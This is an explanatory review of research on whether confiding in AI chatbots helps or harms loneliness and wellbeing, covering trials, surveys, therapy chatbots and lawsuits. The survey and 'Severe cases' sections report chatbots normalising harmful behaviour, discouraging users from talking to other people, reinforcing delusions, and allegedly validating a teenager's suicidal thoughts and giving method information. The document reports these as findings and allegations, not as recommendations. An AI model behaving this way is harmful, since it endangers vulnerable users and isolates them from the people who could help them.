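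In other respects the trial may understate the risk. Talking for ten minutes a day about a topic from a menu is a mild form of emotional use, and Llama 3.1 is far less capable than the assistants people use today. Most participants also had not sought out an AI for company. Lonelier people and heavy AI users were more susceptible to the AI's influence, and both groups are probably more common among people who confide in a chatbot every night.

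The trial also had no randomly assigned group that went without AI. It can show that a warm model creates more attachment than a cold one, but if a month of talking to any chatbot makes people somewhat dependent, that effect would occur in both groups and not show up in the comparison. The single-session study partly fills this gap, but people were not randomly assigned to it. A stronger trial would randomly assign people to no AI, one session or a month of sessions, then record how much they used AI over the following months. Kirk and colleagues asked only how likely people thought they were to seek AI companionship again, and many people don't do what they say they will.

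## Does emotional use of AI help or harm wellbeing?

Talking to an AI about personal matters often makes people feel a little better straight afterwards, but there is little evidence that ordinary chatbots improve wellbeing for longer. Two trials from 2026 suggest that regular use makes people lonelier, though perhaps only slightly. A few users may also come to serious harm, even if the average results look reassuring.

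### Short-term relief from loneliness

Much of the experimental evidence for benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, participants spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing, and the researchers measured their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. Average loneliness fell from 34 to 27 with the chatbot and from 38 to 31 with another person. It barely changed with YouTube, and it rose among people who did nothing. The researchers concluded that the chatbot worked as well as a person, but the two groups had 54 and 46 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The human partners were strangers from the same paid-work website as the participants.

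A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested which chatbot features affect loneliness. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1. People felt far more "heard" by the companion. Most of the emotional use in the AI Security Institute's survey involved general-purpose assistants, so those users' loneliness probably falls by less than 8.7 points. It may fall by more than 2.1 points, because the researchers had told their assistant to avoid emotional responses, and ChatGPT is friendlier than that.

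De Freitas and colleagues also had 314 people talk to an AI companion every day for a week. Loneliness fell by about 6 points during the average session. Over the week, however, it fell at least as quickly in a control group who only reported their loneliness each day, perhaps because the daily questions felt like someone checking in. The study therefore found daily relief from the companion, but no sign that the relief built up over the week.

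Later trials measured outcomes after a longer time, and their results were less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry, every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell only among the students who texted another student, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Compared with journaling, the chatbot improved students' mood but not their loneliness.

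In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) also found no overall benefit. They randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

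Students regularly meet new people, so a chatbot may help housebound people more. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. That drop alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because loneliness also fell in De Freitas and colleagues' control group.

AI may help people more when it encourages them to talk to other people. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half rehearsed it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who rehearsed were more likely to have the real conversation afterwards.

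### Why therapy chatbots are a separate case

The results are better for chatbots built to treat mental health problems. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their Dartmouth colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use a chatbot called Therabot or to join a waiting list. Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported.

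The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing yet and may put off seeking other help. The result shows that Therabot is better than waiting, but not that it is as good as a therapist or even a friendly general-purpose chatbot.

The result is also weak evidence about ChatGPT. Experts trained Therabot on therapeutic techniques, and the researchers tested it on people with particular conditions and prompted them to use it. A general-purpose assistant has to handle tax questions and panic attacks, even in the same conversation, without a treatment plan or a clinician to choose suitable patients. Heinz and colleagues warned that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

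A chatbot's narrow purpose may matter more than a clinical setting. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. The session reduced distress, which was mainly measured a week later. But the control group only filled in questionnaires, so the trial doesn't show whether this chatbot helped more than an ordinary chat would have.

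### Why people with mental health problems turn to AI

Users often say that AI helps. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide in the past year.

The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 31% said they couldn't afford professional help, and 71% were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Many had people they could trust but chose not to confide in them. If that is typical, shorter waiting lists would remove only some of the demand for emotional support from AI.

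Three quarters of respondents found the conversations helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. These figures show that users value the conversations, but not that they end up better off. The respondents had all chosen to use AI for support, and someone who feels relieved after a conversation can't easily tell how they would have felt if they had rung a friend instead.

People who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits as other users, but more reliance on AI and more harmful experiences. Overall, 54% of users had seen a chatbot normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 90% had. Heavier users did not report more of this behaviour, so the amount of use doesn't explain the difference. Chatbots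 may respond worse in more dangerous conversations, or people in crisis may remember bad responses better.

### Trials that found no lasting benefit

Two large trials tested GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on personal topics. In the first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

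In the first version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, and this claim still circulates. Their analysis adjusted for how long people talked each day, which can distort a randomised comparison because the assigned conditions affected how long people talked. The revised result of no significant effect is the better one to cite.

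In a four-week trial, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end than those who spent less, even after adjustment for their starting levels. The associations were small, and the researchers did not randomise time spent, so a bad month could have led people both to talk to ChatGPT more and to feel lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks was better or worse than not using it.

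In the second trial, the AI Security Institute gave 2,302 UK residents one 20-minute conversation each with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. More than 60% followed advice even when the stakes were high.

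Following the advice did not make people better off than those who had chatted about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Luettgau and colleagues write both that personal advice made people feel worse at first and that the conversations temporarily boosted wellbeing. Both statements make sense if everyone's mood improved but the hobby group's improved more.

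Advice based on details about the user did slightly better than generic advice, by 0.05 at follow-up, but no better than talking about hobbies. An assistant that stores months of conversations has far more information about its user than the AI in this trial had, so the benefit of personal detail could be larger in ordinary use.

The trial is good evidence that discussing problems with a chatbot is no more beneficial than having a pleasant chat with one. But because both groups talked to an AI, it doesn't show whether either is better than not using a chatbot.

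### Does AI make people lonely, or do lonely people turn to AI?

Surveys of companion app users tend to find lower wellbeing among people who use AI for company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI for *The Rise of AI Companions*. Those who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used the app intensively or confided in it a lot. Yet heavier use of the app in general went with higher wellbeing, so time spent on it is probably not the problem in itself.

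People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to seek companionship from the app, and that alone could explain their lower wellbeing. A one-time survey can't distinguish this from harm done by the app. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* nevertheless reported that confiding in chatbots made some people feel worse, a stronger claim than the data support.

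Studies that follow people over time give somewhat better evidence. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more at the start tended to keep using it more, and heavier users at follow-up had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. The estimated effects of initial use through continued use were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The follow-up survey measured current app use, time with other people and wellbeing all at once, so the order of events remains unclear. Because 63% of the original group did not take part in the follow-up, the results could also reflect who chose to reply.

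Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did more to separate the two directions. They surveyed people four times over a year and checked whether changes in loneliness came before or after changes in chatbot use. Half of the 2,149 participants lived in the UK, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

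Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that people who increased their use later felt more isolated. The second result appeared with a single question about emotional isolation but not with a broader scale of social connection. Lower social connection still predicted more chatbot use later, so the evidence that lonely people turn to AI is firmer than the evidence that AI makes them lonelier. Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory and advised caution.

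Randomised trials can show whether AI use causes loneliness, because they assign people to use AI at random, whether or not they are lonely. In the largest, a French trial reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. Osmonbekov reported that they also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested that talking to AI might prolong brooding in some people and make them less inclined to go out or ring someone.

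The sample had 12,365 people, about 6,180 in each group, so a difference of only about 0.035 standard deviations (1.96 × √(2/6,180)) would be statistically significant. The average harm could therefore be real but too slight for most people to notice. These participants also talked to AI because researchers asked them to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second paper based on Fang and colleagues' trial, suggests that people who seek out such conversations may get more from them.

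A trial published in November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoids that objection by taking away AI that people were already using. The 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than a control group of 319. They also socialised more, though their satisfaction with their social lives did not improve significantly. They gave up AI for every purpose, including work, so the benefit may have had little to do with emotional conversations. For example, people who stop using a chatbot for coding questions might ask a colleague instead.

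Judging by these two trials, AI use is more likely to harm the average user than to bring lasting benefit, at least for loneliness. One trial had participants add personal conversations with AI and the other had them stop using AI altogether. In both, the group that used AI more was lonelier and spent less time with other people. Participants knew which group they were in, and many people expect AI to be isolating, which may have influenced their answers. Kirk and colleagues' finding that warm and cold chatbots had similar effects on wellbeing doesn't contradict these results, because everyone in that comparison used AI.

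### Severe cases

The most serious allegations concern suicide and delusions. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its court response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

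Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

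A complaint is one side's account. A complete chat log can show how a chatbot responded, but not what would have happened without it. Varadarajan and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots appeared to amplify users' delusional beliefs. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT has 800 million users, the figure Luettgau and colleagues give, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them may have been suicidal before they opened the app, but the chatbot's response could still affect what happens to them.

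Trials of a few thousand people are too small to rule out rare, severe harm. If none of 2,302 participants has a severe reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 2,302, or 0.13%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 800 million users, that would be about a million people. Such cases would also barely change the average. If one person in 1,000 got worse by two standard deviations, mean wellbeing would fall by 0.002 standard deviations, well within Luettgau and colleagues' margin of error of about 0.05.

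Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6% to 8% of each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. If the trial's nine groups were about equal in size, the control group had roughly 250 people, so the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about three percentage points.

The trial was also much safer than ordinary use. Participants had one short conversation, and a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. The lawsuits involve vulnerable people and long series of conversations, and researchers can't ethically recreate those conditions in a trial.

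### What practitioners and users think

Varadarajan and colleagues say that researchers who make recommendations on AI in mental health largely want it to assist practitioners, not to treat people by itself. They add that the American Psychological Association has called general-purpose chatbots "unpredictable" in managing crises.

Clinicians are well placed to notice new kinds of harm, such as a chatbot agreeing with a patient's delusion, but they cannot easily judge how common it is, because people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT have no reason to tell a psychologist. Clinicians may also have a professional interest in the answer. Polls of the general public are even less informative about effects, since most respondents have never used AI for emotional support, but they do show what kinds of use people would accept.

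Users' stated preferences about chatbots need checking against their behaviour. Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents rated honesty about uncertainty as the most important of seven qualities in an AI giving emotional support, and warmth as the least important. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, however, people found warm chatbots more engaging and became more attached to them.

Clinicians and users may also disagree about what a chatbot should do when someone mentions suicide. Clinical guidelines favour directing people at high risk to human help, but the respondents at highest risk had the weakest preference for this over continuing the conversation. One possible compromise is for the chatbot to suggest contacting a friend, relative or peer. People who had received this suggestion had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, while those who had been pointed to professional or crisis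 support were no more likely to report contacting a professional. This is only a correlation, and people with friends to call may have been more likely to get the suggestion, but a trial could test it fairly easily.
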